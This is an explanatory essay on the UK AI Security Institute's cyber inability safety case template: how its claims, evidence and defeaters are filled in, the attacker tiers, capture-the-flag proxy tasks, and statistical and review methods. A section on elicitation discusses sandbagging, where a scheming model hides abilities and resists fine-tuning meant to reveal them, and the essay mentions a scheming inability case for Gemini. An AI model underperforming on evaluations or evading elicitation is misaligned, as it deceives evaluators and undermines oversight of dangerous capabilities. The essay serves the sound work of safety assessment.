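# Safety case templates for frontier AI: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber inability template and its reuse

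## What a safety case template is and why AISI publishes them

A safety case template is an argument that a certain kind of system is safe, with gaps for the facts about a particular system. A developer can fill the gaps with its own test results, and a reviewer can check which result supports which conclusion. Critics can challenge a step of the reasoning before any company publishes a finished case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a template in November 2024 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. That template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the skills to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute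 until February 2025, and older documents use that name.

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation. Writers on AI mostly borrow their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, repeats it. Under this definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that gives readers convincing, understandable and sound grounds for believing a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment matters a good deal for AI. A developer can take a model offline if it runs on the developer's own servers, but not once people have downloaded copies, so the two kinds of release need different safety cases.

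*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits the definition of a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its example of an objective, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million per year, or more, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Its example of scope includes an expiry condition, under which the developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin. The system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a developer who reports running every recommended test must also explain why those tests are enough. A safety case also differs from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which are company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities. It applies to one system, and it has to justify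 the framework's thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think well of them. Critics in safety engineering have long complained that they can give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

### Templates and sketches

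AISI works with two kinds of unfinished safety case, sketches and templates. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues define a sketch as a best guess at how to write the argument for a particular system, and a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in for a particular system. The writer of a sketch invents the details that a template leaves to the developer.

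AISI wants both templates and sketches, for reasons it gave in *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024). Its example is a system of controls around an AI model, which a "red team" of testers tries to break. A sketch of that case has to specify whether the testers may keep trying different attacks until one succeeds. Such details make gaps in the argument easier to find, but they also tie the sketch to a single set of assumptions, so it applies less widely than a template. AISI concluded that it needs templates for breadth and sketches for depth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) covers a single training method, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

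Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) described two extremes of template in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. With a legal template for a will, somebody else has done all the thinking, while a Microsoft Word template takes care of the routine parts and leaves the hard work to the user. They wanted to provide scaffolding, with enough discussion of each structure for users to adapt it. Goemans and colleagues credit that work as an influence, and their template is also closer to scaffolding than to the will. A developer using it still has to choose the threats and the tests, and defend both choices.

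### The notation, on a small example

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British safety consultancy Adelard. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to the narrower claims beneath it, and evidence supports the narrowest claims. Most people draw the whole structure as a tree.

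Suppose a developer claims that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No test measures that directly, so the developer begins by dividing the claim into parts, a step called *decomposition*. It lists the ways the model might help an attacker and claims that the risk from each is acceptable. For example, a data analyst with no security training might use the model to find flaws in a power company's software. The division works only if the list is complete, and the developer records that assumption as a *side-claim* attached to the step. The developer must also assume that many acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues simply assume this in a footnote to their small example of the step.

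The entry about the analyst is still too vague to test, so the developer next uses *substitution*, replacing a claim about the world with a claim about something similar that it can measure. "The model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model scored no higher on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises than a cybersecurity apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years of professional experience. This step has its own side-claim, that the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks. In this example, the *evidence* at the bottom of the tree is the test results, perhaps with an independent review of how the testers obtained them.

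A *defeater* is a stated reason why part of a safety case might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a report of real attackers using the model to break into a power company. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason for doubt. Goemans and colleagues give the example that testers under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on. This would not show that the model is dangerous, but its low score would be weak evidence that it is safe. A developer who writes defeaters into the tree must either answer them or let reviewers see that they are unanswered.

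The main alternative to CAE, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), breaks goals into sub-goals in much the same way but has six kinds of building block and two kinds of connector. Goemans and colleagues preferred CAE because newcomers can read its diagrams more easily.

### Inability and the other kinds of argument

The names for the main types of AI safety argument come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). An *inability* argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A *control* argument is that it could not do so given safeguards such as monitoring. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system consistently behaves well, even though it could cause the harm. In the fourth type, *deference*, humans rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move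 through the four in that order as systems grow stronger.

Clymer and colleagues also gave inability arguments a standard structure, and the cyber template is recognisably based on it. A red team works out how users or the AI system itself might cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks that anyone able to carry out those plans ought to manage. The argument requires that the system fails these tasks even after training on them, and that there is reason to think such training brings out what the system can do. It also requires that the failure persists for as long as the system is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues consider this last condition hard to justify, because users will connect a model to other software in ways that no red team thought of.

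AISI chose inability for its first template because the argument is the simplest and developers were already relying on it. Companies that cited weak test scores in 2024 as a reason to release a model were making an inability argument without writing it down. The template suits models of low capability. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the level at which a model would need stronger protections, because small doubts about the tests begin to matter. Stronger models need arguments about safeguards too, but a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still needs an inability argument that the model is not capable of causing harm intentionally.

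### Where reusable safety arguments come from

According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and spread after a series of industrial accidents discredited the older practice of following fixed design rules. Engineers soon began to reuse one another's arguments, usually by copying text from the last project. Kelly and McDermid explain in *Safety Case Patterns* that no two projects are quite the same, so an assumption that held for one system can fail for the next without anyone noticing. If the original argument was faulty, nobody can trace where it was copied. In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997), Kelly and McDermid proposed a more orderly way to reuse arguments.

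Kelly and McDermid's remedy was the safety case pattern, a GSN diagram with placeholders such as "{System X}" and a written description of what the pattern is for. The example they worked out in full concerns the British principle that operators must reduce risks until the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The pattern has three branches, for intolerable, tolerable and negligible risks, and comes with a list of pitfalls, such as defining these categories so that some level of risk falls outside all three. Kelly and McDermid insisted on the written description because they thought people would apply a pattern in ignorance unless it was clear where the pattern should not be used. AISI's template only partly meets this requirement, because AISI told users that the argument weakens as models improve but gave no score at which to stop using it.

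Later work made the parts smaller and tried them on real projects. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) used a set of patterns in two real-world case studies and judged them partly on whether they exposed "assurance deficits" (gaps in the grounds for confidence). In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) studied the structure of real cases and extracted a small set of standard steps for CAE, including decomposition and substitution.

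In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard produced the first large set of safety case templates for systems with machine learning. They wrote them for Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. The templates covered safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes to the system over time. The team also held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail. However, their running example was an autonomous vehicle, which has a far narrower range of uses than a general-purpose model.

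AISI announced its own programme in August 2024. It planned to act as a hub, writing sketches, supporting other groups that wrote them, and red-teaming the results. Its partners were Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two AI companies it did not name. The plan focused on loss of control over models more advanced than any that existed at the time. The cyber template followed three months later and addressed the more immediate problem of people misusing models already on sale.

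In February 2025 AISI staff wrote about how companies might use safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues connected them to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Buhl and colleagues gave everyday examples in an accompanying post, such as an incident team consulting the safety case when someone posts a way around a model's safeguards on social media. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, or even how to word its top-level claim. Others have since taken up the format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, presents a framework of reusable templates.

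### What AISI hoped to gain, and what it left out

AISI published the template mainly because the inability argument already existed but had not been written down. It reasoned that a written version would let people find the exact points on which they disagree and see how the argument might fail for future systems. It reported that comments on drafts had already revealed many such disagreements. The August programme adds another reason, which is that anyone, including companies, academics and civil society groups, should be able to inspect the work and build on it.

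Feakins and colleagues' criticism of the cyber template gives some support to the point about disagreement. They come from safety engineering and think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object to one box in the template, where the claim that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows writers to skip the argument where the support is straightforward or the audience understands it well. A claim about attacks that nobody has seen yet hardly meets either condition, so the objection looks fair. It is also far more useful than a general complaint that the tests prove too little, and the critics could make it only because the diagram was public.

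AISI called the template a proof of concept. It invited organisations to start applying similar templates to real systems and asked developers who were considering this to get in touch. It acknowledged that the template is only part of a safety case and covers a single area of risk. A full case for a model of that time would also need arguments about people and organisations, for example that the company has a sound safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right training. Feakins and colleagues would want a safety case to cover even more. In their field, it begins before the system exists and records the design decisions that made the system safe, whereas most of the AI work they surveyed concerns release. Goemans and colleagues built their template around decisions to deploy and don't claim to cover a system's whole life.

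AISI did not say how much risk is too much, either. Governments had agreed in Seoul to develop thresholds together, and they were still working on them in November 2024. Goemans and colleagues worded their top claim as "no unacceptable cyber risk" and did not attach a number. They argued that nobody could yet reliably measure a frontier model against one, and that a number would make the methods look more rigorous than they are. What counts as acceptable also depends on a system's benefits, which they left out of the analysis. A developer who fills in the template therefore has to get a standard for acceptable risk from another source.

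## Filling in the cyber inability template

A developer fills in the template from the top down. Goemans and colleagues label each node with a letter (C for a claim, A for an argument, E for evidence, D for a defeater) and a number that gives its place in the tree. Labels such as C3.x mark side-claims. The developer starts at C1.1, the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and has to describe the deployment: who gets access, how fast, and whether they can download the model. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, a simplification that causes problems once the developer has test scores.

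### From the objective to risk models

Argument A1 divides cyber risk into conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel ones (C2.2). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) quote C2.1 as saying that the system "would not uplift threat actors using conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. "Uplift" means helping an attacker perform like one from a higher skill tier, so the claim doesn't cover attacks that an AI system runs alone or an increase in the number of attacks. A "realistic setting" includes the tools, extra training and computing budget that real users could add. Because the claim has to hold without safeguards, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

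C2.2 is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of, so the developer's evidence consists of plans for monitoring the model's use and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), revising the safety case when something new turns up (E2.2), and taking the model offline in an emergency (E2.3). Feakins and colleagues' objection, that such evidence doesn't by itself support a claim of no risk, applies here. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters. Harm may occur before monitoring can catch it, especially once people have downloaded the model (D2.1). A company may also fail to follow its own emergency procedure because it loses money by withdrawing a product (D2.2). The template contains no answer to either defeater, so a developer has to write one.

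Side-claim C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues assume this without further argument because they treat the two as opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. Their definitions are not quite opposites, however. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel one uses unknown methods that depend on speculative AI capabilities. A technique that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. The developer can close the gap by defining "novel" as everything that is not conventional, but monitoring would then have more to cover.

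Argument A2 then breaks C2.1 into risk models, each made up of a threat actor from one of seven tiers, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues follow one risk model to the bottom of the tree. Its claim, C3.1, is that the system cannot uplift a "Technical Non-Expert" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

| Tier | Experience | Resources |
|---|---|---|
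| Non-Technical Novice | No technical, coding or security skills, e.g. a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical Non-Expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge, e.g. a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity Practitioner | 3–10 years, with a technical specialism | Up to $1,000 |
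| Cybersecurity Expert | No definition given | No definition given |
| Moderately Resourced Nation State | Many specialists; the tier includes commercial intrusion companies | $1m–$10m and several months per operation |
| Well-Resourced Nation State | Significant expertise in all areas | $10m–$1bn and years per operation |

The four lowest tiers have the same budget and differ only in skill. The budget then jumps from $1,000 to at least $1 million, with only the undefined "Expert" tier in between, so a criminal gang with $100,000 doesn't clearly fit any tier. AISI has since partly filled this gap for its own tests. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, expert-level tasks correspond to ten or more years of experience.

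The developer must justify its list of risk models (C3.x) with published threat research or an outside review (E3.1). *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a workable method. The developer takes a severe outcome, traces the steps an attacker must complete to reach it, and looks for those where attackers usually get stuck. AI help at one of those steps is a reason to include the risk model. Defeater D3.1 is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a list drawn from public sources may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which may help a large company more than a small one.

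### Testing the easiest risk models first

Seven tiers, several ways of doing harm and a range of targets produce far more combinations than anyone can test. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for tests of at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. The AI Security Institute reasons in its summary that a system that cannot manage the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of the harder ones.

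This works for people, who mostly learn the basics before the advanced material. It works for a model only if the same things are hard for it, and often they aren't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily completes others that humans find hard. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives a small example, a novice who tackled security challenges with an AI framework. On a challenge that took other solvers 1.8 hours on average, the novice needed seven, partly because the framework could not use a standard debugging tool correctly and the novice had to do a calculation by hand. The challenge that took other solvers longest, an average of 7.7 hours, took the novice a recorded four. One person's results prove little, but a developer who had tested only the challenge that was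 shorter for other solvers would have badly misjudged how the novice would do on the longer one.

The easiest-first premise also depends on who receives the help. A model that cannot guide a data analyst through an attack might still save a specialist weeks of reading code. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled ones, so the premise hides a gap that already exists in those frameworks.

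A developer can check the premise with little extra work by adding some harder tasks. The AISI comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks: 18 at technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. If a model's success rate falls steadily as the levels get harder, the premise has some support for that model. If the model fails apprentice tasks but solves practitioner ones, the developer has to return to A2 and argue the harder risk models separately.

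### From risk models to proxy tasks

Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real power company, so argument A3 replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". A computer can grade the result by checking whether the solver found the string. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities (C4.1) and another covers exploiting them (C4.2). Tasks in the first suite range from locating a known flaw with the help of a short description to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss. The second suite includes attacks on websites and operating systems. Each suite has score thresholds that correspond to the tiers of attacker.

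The argument at this stage depends mostly on the side-claim C4.x, that these tasks and thresholds are adequate. Argument A4 splits it into the adequacy of the tasks (C5.1) and of the thresholds (C5.2). For C5.1, the developer must show that the challenges predict real ability, either because they resemble the steps of a real attack or because people who do well on them also do well at real attacks. The evidence (E5.1 and E5.2) can come from experiments or expert opinion. Goemans and colleagues also suggest checking whether anyone can forecast how the results will carry over to untested conditions.

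The Frontier Model Forum points out that testers in capture-the-flag challenges tell the model exactly what to look for, which no one does for a real attacker, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training. The second problem is less serious for an inability argument. Leaked solutions raise the model's score, so a low score is still informative.

Defeater D5.1 is that testers may pick tasks the model does badly on. D5.2 is that combined scores within or between suites may not reflect real-world capability, because skills interact. For example, a model might fall just short of one threshold for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, yet still be useful to an attacker who alternates between the two. Outside validation of the tasks helps with D5.1 more than with D5.2. Goemans and colleagues then assume without evidence that task selection and thresholds are the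 only aspects of the proxy tasks that matter (C5.x). The number of tasks also matters, as the example below shows.

### Where the thresholds come from

To set a threshold, the developer needs to know how Technical Non-Experts and Cybersecurity Apprentices perform on the tasks with only internet search, because C3.1 fails if the AI closes the gap between the two groups. Goemans and colleagues think experiments with real people are the ideal way to measure this baseline.

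A mistake in this baseline can easily favour the developer, because the higher the apprentices score, the more capable a model can be and still pass. The baseline will be too high if the recruits are more skilled than apprentices, or if they find published solutions through a search engine. So the developer should report who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists details that are easily applied to cyber tests: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline must explain why and describe what they used instead.

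Even a careful baseline is imprecise. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, intermediate solvers took an average of 1.7 hours on one challenge, with a standard deviation of 2.0 hours, and 7.7 hours on another, with a standard deviation of 9.1. With this much variation within one skill level, adding or removing a few participants can change the average substantially. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Study participants also lack an attacker's motives, such as collecting a ransom, and few would spend several weeks on one target, as the template assumes an apprentice can.

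### From proxy tasks to evaluation

The developer now chooses how to measure performance. Claims C6.1 to C6.n each describe an evaluation setup. A side-claim (C6.x) states that these setups suit the risk model, and it needs expert support (E6.1). In a fully automated test, an AI agent (a model with software tools that let it act) works alone. In an automated test with human oversight, a person can give hints or repair the agent's setup, and testers vary the amount of help to find the least that the model needs. A human uplift study is a randomised trial in which some people attempt the tasks with the AI and others without it.

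Uplift studies match the wording of C3.1 most closely, but they are expensive and hard to run well. They can also miss a route that automated tests cover, in which an attacker with some technical skill builds an agent around the model. That agent might outperform the same attacker typing questions into a chat window. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) combined the two approaches at a university contest, where 41 participants worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. The challenges were new, so neither group could draw on published solutions. To meet the template's definition of an uplift study, a design like this would also need people randomly assigned to work without the assistant.

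Goemans and colleagues work through only one setup, the automated test with human oversight. Argument A6 turns the claim about the model's ability into the claim that the system did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline during evaluation (C7.1). The developer supplies the result and a second review of it (E7.1), meant to catch errors in running or interpreting the test. The developer must also establish that the testers elicited as much capability from the model as the risk model requires (C7.x). Goemans and colleagues list no defeaters for the choice of setup or for the score itself, and their remaining three all concern elicitation.

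### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

Argument A7 divides the ways of underestimating a model into weak effort by the testers, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation" (C8.1), and sandbagging by the model (C8.2). Effort is weak if it falls short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage, so the standard rises with the attacker's skill. The paper's text once mislabels prosaic underelicitation as C7.1, which is the node for the test score.

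Even actors in the lowest tiers can afford long attack runs. In the AISI comparison, one long attack simulation with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs roughly $85 for 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), so a Technical Non-Expert with $1,000 could pay for eleven. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon tests, to keep results comparable over time, and warns that the results understate what models can do. A developer who copied that limit into a safety case would have trouble defending C8.1.

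For skilled attackers, the developer needs state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers refine the prompts, tools and agent software over several rounds and fine-tune the model on examples of successful work. They stop when they see no more accidental failures and further effort brings little improvement. The developer documents this process for independent review and can add evidence that it followed outside guidelines or passed an audit of its internal processes (E8.1). It also checks public leaderboards for better techniques (E8.2) and reports the results of fine-tuning (E8.3).

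Some people keep their best techniques to themselves, so the developer's view of the state of the art is incomplete (D8.1). A nation state may also have better training data than the developer, such as a private database of vulnerabilities (D8.2). Goemans and colleagues propose addressing both problems by setting thresholds conservatively enough that some improvement after release would not be dangerous, but they don't say how large the margin should be.

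Fine-tuning is also the main evidence against sandbagging. If a model hides an ability, training it on correct solutions should bring the ability out. Defeater D8.3 is that a scheming model might get around this training. Goemans and colleagues argue that it would need a sudden jump in capability to do so, and that developers can look for such jumps by tracking performance across models of increasing size. They concede that fine-tuning can fail even without scheming, because the example solutions may not suit the way the model works or the training may not carry over to new tasks. In 2024 they thought sandbagging was very unlikely in the models of that time and less relevant to a safety case about human misuse.

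The side-claim C8.x, that weak effort by testers and sandbagging are the only important causes of underestimation, is also assumed without support. It is a safer assumption than C5.x, because almost any failure to elicit an ability comes from either the testers or the model.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model's ability to find vulnerabilities (the figures here are invented). Apprentices solve 35% of the tasks, and the AI agent solves 11 of 40, or 27.5%. C7.1 is then literally true, because the agent did not score higher than the baseline. But C7.1 covers only one test result. The developer needs to support the claim above it, about what the model can do, and 40 tasks are a small sample of those the developer could have chosen.

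A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The 95% interval contains every rate p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error for n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 35% and n = 40, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the agent's score of 27.5% (11 out of 40) is only one standard error below 35%. The interval runs from about 16% to 43%. A model as good as an apprentice, or somewhat better, could easily have got the same score, so the claim passes on the point score but the developer has not established it.

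If the agent solves 55 out of 200 tasks, its score is again 27.5%, but the standard error at the 35% baseline falls to about 3.4 points. The score is then 2.2 standard errors below the baseline. The interval runs from about 22% to 34%, so its upper end is just below the baseline.

The method used to calculate uncertainty intervals matters with so few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the usual textbook formula is unreliable for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on yes/no data. With 30 items, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the common bootstrap method, which resamples the data.

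The 200 tasks must also be different from one another. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks also produce 200 results, but an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the repeated attempts add much less information than new tasks would. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to justify their sample size and number of runs, explain any dependence between results, and state which analyses they planned in advance. A developer using the template could commit beforehand to comparing the top of the interval, rather than the score itself, with the baseline. Small samples also weaken the check on the easiest-first premise, because a model that fails all eight expert-level tasks in a suite like AISI's could still have a true success rate of up to about 32%.

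So far the example has treated the apprentices' 35% as exact. If that figure came from 70 successes in 200 independent attempts, it also has a margin of error. The 7.5-point gap between the apprentices and the agent is then only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so even the larger test no longer establishes the claim.

More tasks and more apprentices would settle that, but not whether the tasks resemble an attack on a power company, or whether a score of 35% marks the point at which a data analyst with AI help becomes as dangerous as an apprentice. AISI says that its narrow tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks, and that its more elaborate simulated networks have lacked active defenders. An agent could fail puzzles that have no counterpart in a real intrusion, and apprentices could do badly in an afternoon on problems they would solve in three weeks.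 To reduce these doubts, which concern C5.1 and C5.2, the developer needs evidence that people's scores on the suite correlate with their success in realistic operations. Goemans and colleagues concede that reliable data of this kind are lacking and that an inability case is less credible without them.

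## Checking a completed template: missing evidence, weak steps and confidence

A reviewer should check the reasoning in a completed template before looking at the test scores, because no score can support a conclusion that doesn't follow from the claims beneath it. For each step of the tree, the reviewer supposes that every sub-claim and side-claim is true, then tries to describe a situation in which the claim above them is still false. If there is one, the developer must add an assumption or weaken the claim.

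In 2025 Barrett and colleagues used the cyber template as a test case for Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised for judging safety cases. Above the level of evidence, the method permits only two rules of logic: joining true claims with "and", and concluding B from A together with "if A, then B". A side-claim supplies the "if A, then B", so a step without one is incomplete. A measurement never proves a claim outright, so the reviewer decides whether the evidence is strong enough to proceed as if the claim were true.

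The template's top step, from three claims to the conclusion that cyber risk is acceptable (C1.1), fails the check. The claims are that the system would not raise any attacker to a higher skill tier in conventional attacks (C2.1), that it poses no risk of novel attacks (C2.2), and that those two kinds of attack are the only ones that matter (C2.x). All three would be true of a model that let existing criminals launch ten times as many conventional attacks without making anyone more skilled, yet the risk could still be unacceptable. A model that carries out conventional attacks by itself causes the same problem. Goemans and colleagues listed both possibilities as subjects for further research and in 2024 considered autonomous attacks speculative. AISI now measures autonomous cyber ability, so a developer using the template today needs either a wider definition of uplift or another branch of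 the argument.

### Repairing the claim about novel attacks

No argument could link C2.2 to its evidence, which is a bigger problem than the one Feakins and colleagues raise, that the template doesn't include such an argument. In their own worked example, the lowest goals also rest directly on evidence, as GSN allows. Suppose the developer's monitoring, revision and emergency plans all work perfectly. If someone uses the model for a new kind of attack, the developer notices within hours and takes the model offline by evening, but the attack has still happened, so the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattacks" is false.

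The plans can support the weaker claim that the developer would notice new harms and deal with them in time. Because this claim depends on a safeguard, the argument is no longer an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues show how to build such an argument in their expanded version of the branch. They allow one day to detect a new type of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. They also add a claim that such an attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in those seven days. They stress that the details are hypothetical. Their version still has "no risk" at the top, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. A repaired step could read as follows:

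Claim: any new type of cyberattack that depends on the system will cause at most H of harm.

1. Monitoring detects the new type of attack within t₁ days of its first use.
2. Within t₂ days of detection, the developer recognises that the safety case no longer holds.
3. Within t₃ days of that, the developer blocks this use of the system, by withdrawing it if necessary.
4. Such an attack causes at most H of harm in its first t₁ + t₂ + t₃ days.
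5. Side-claim: there are no other delays, and blocking the use ends the harm.

The conclusion now follows. The step above it also needs the assumption that H is acceptable for as many new types of attack as the developer expects, on top of the risk from conventional attacks.

The repair also shows which evidence is missing. The template's three plans belong under the first three claims, and nothing in the template supports the fourth. Barrett and colleagues sketch an argument from history, that no novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. But that figure leaves out losses before detection, and they note that some novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The side-claim fails for a model that people can download, and it is doubtful for any model that has already written an attacker's tools. A successful shutdown drill is weak evidence for the third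 claim, because nobody loses revenue in a drill. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision.

Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept a leftover doubt only after assessing its risk. This is difficult even for a careful developer if the doubt is whether monitoring would catch an unknown kind of attack, because it requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues have no solution, but they suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb an attack and recover.

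### Looking for what the developer left out

Several of the template's side-claims are that a list is complete, and three of these have no evidence. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. A reviewer can't prove that a list is complete, but can show that it isn't by finding one item that belongs on it and is missing.

It helps if reviewers write their own list of risk models before they see the developer's. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both sides missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If the developer lists 20 risk models, the reviewers list 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the lists contain 23 distinct models, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because an attack method that governments keep secret is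 hard for both sides to find.

Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of possible defeaters, with an example for each. Four of their checks apply directly to this template:

- Equivocation: does "uplift" mean the same thing at the top of the tree as it does near the test scores?
- Circularity: did the people who designed a test already assume that AI systems lack the ability in question?
- Confirmation bias: did the developer choose an unusually hard proxy task, so that a low score was likely?
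- Interaction between safety cases: are the assumptions in this case compatible with those in the developer's other cases?

A team writing a safety case is badly placed to answer such questions about its own work, because it wants to show that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues don't expect good intentions to remove this bias. They propose to balance it with opposing arguments, much as a court sets a prosecutor against a defence lawyer. The team first attacks its own argument, for instance by supposing that the case has failed and asking why. People from elsewhere in the company then challenge it, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The team revises the case after each round and records any doubts it could not answer. In one example Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

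The biases cancel only if the challengers know enough to test the case properly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a published Google DeepMind case. That case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of a top human. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had required no stealth, and found that a faulty software deployment in 2012 had cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. They also judged that the test results gave only weak support to the claim about real deployment. But they had little contact with the company and no description of its oversight arrangements, so they spent much of their time reconstructing information that a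 developer could have given them.

Reviewers should also read the list of resolved defeaters with some suspicion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and calls for authors to record why they dismissed each defeater. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an existing measure that counts how many of the listed defeaters the authors have resolved. The cyber template lists eight, so a developer who had resolved four could improve the score from 4 out of 8 to 12 out of 16 by adding eight trivial defeaters and resolving them all.

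### How small doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues suggested that later work attach probabilities to their true-or-false claims. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the seven-day claim in their expanded branch. The claim has seven components: three pieces of evidence (for detection, revision and shutdown), a side-claim about the quality of each, and a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. The probabilities express confidence in the argument, not the chance of an attack.

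Two methods combine the confidence in each of the seven components into confidence in the whole fragment. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities. The sum of doubts adds the seven chances of being wrong and subtracts the total from one. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993⁷ = 0.952 by the first method, and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951 by the second). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole fragment is only about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

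| Confidence in the seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% in each | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 95% in each | 70% | 65% |
| Barrett and colleagues' illustrative values, 60% to 90% | 17% | 0% |

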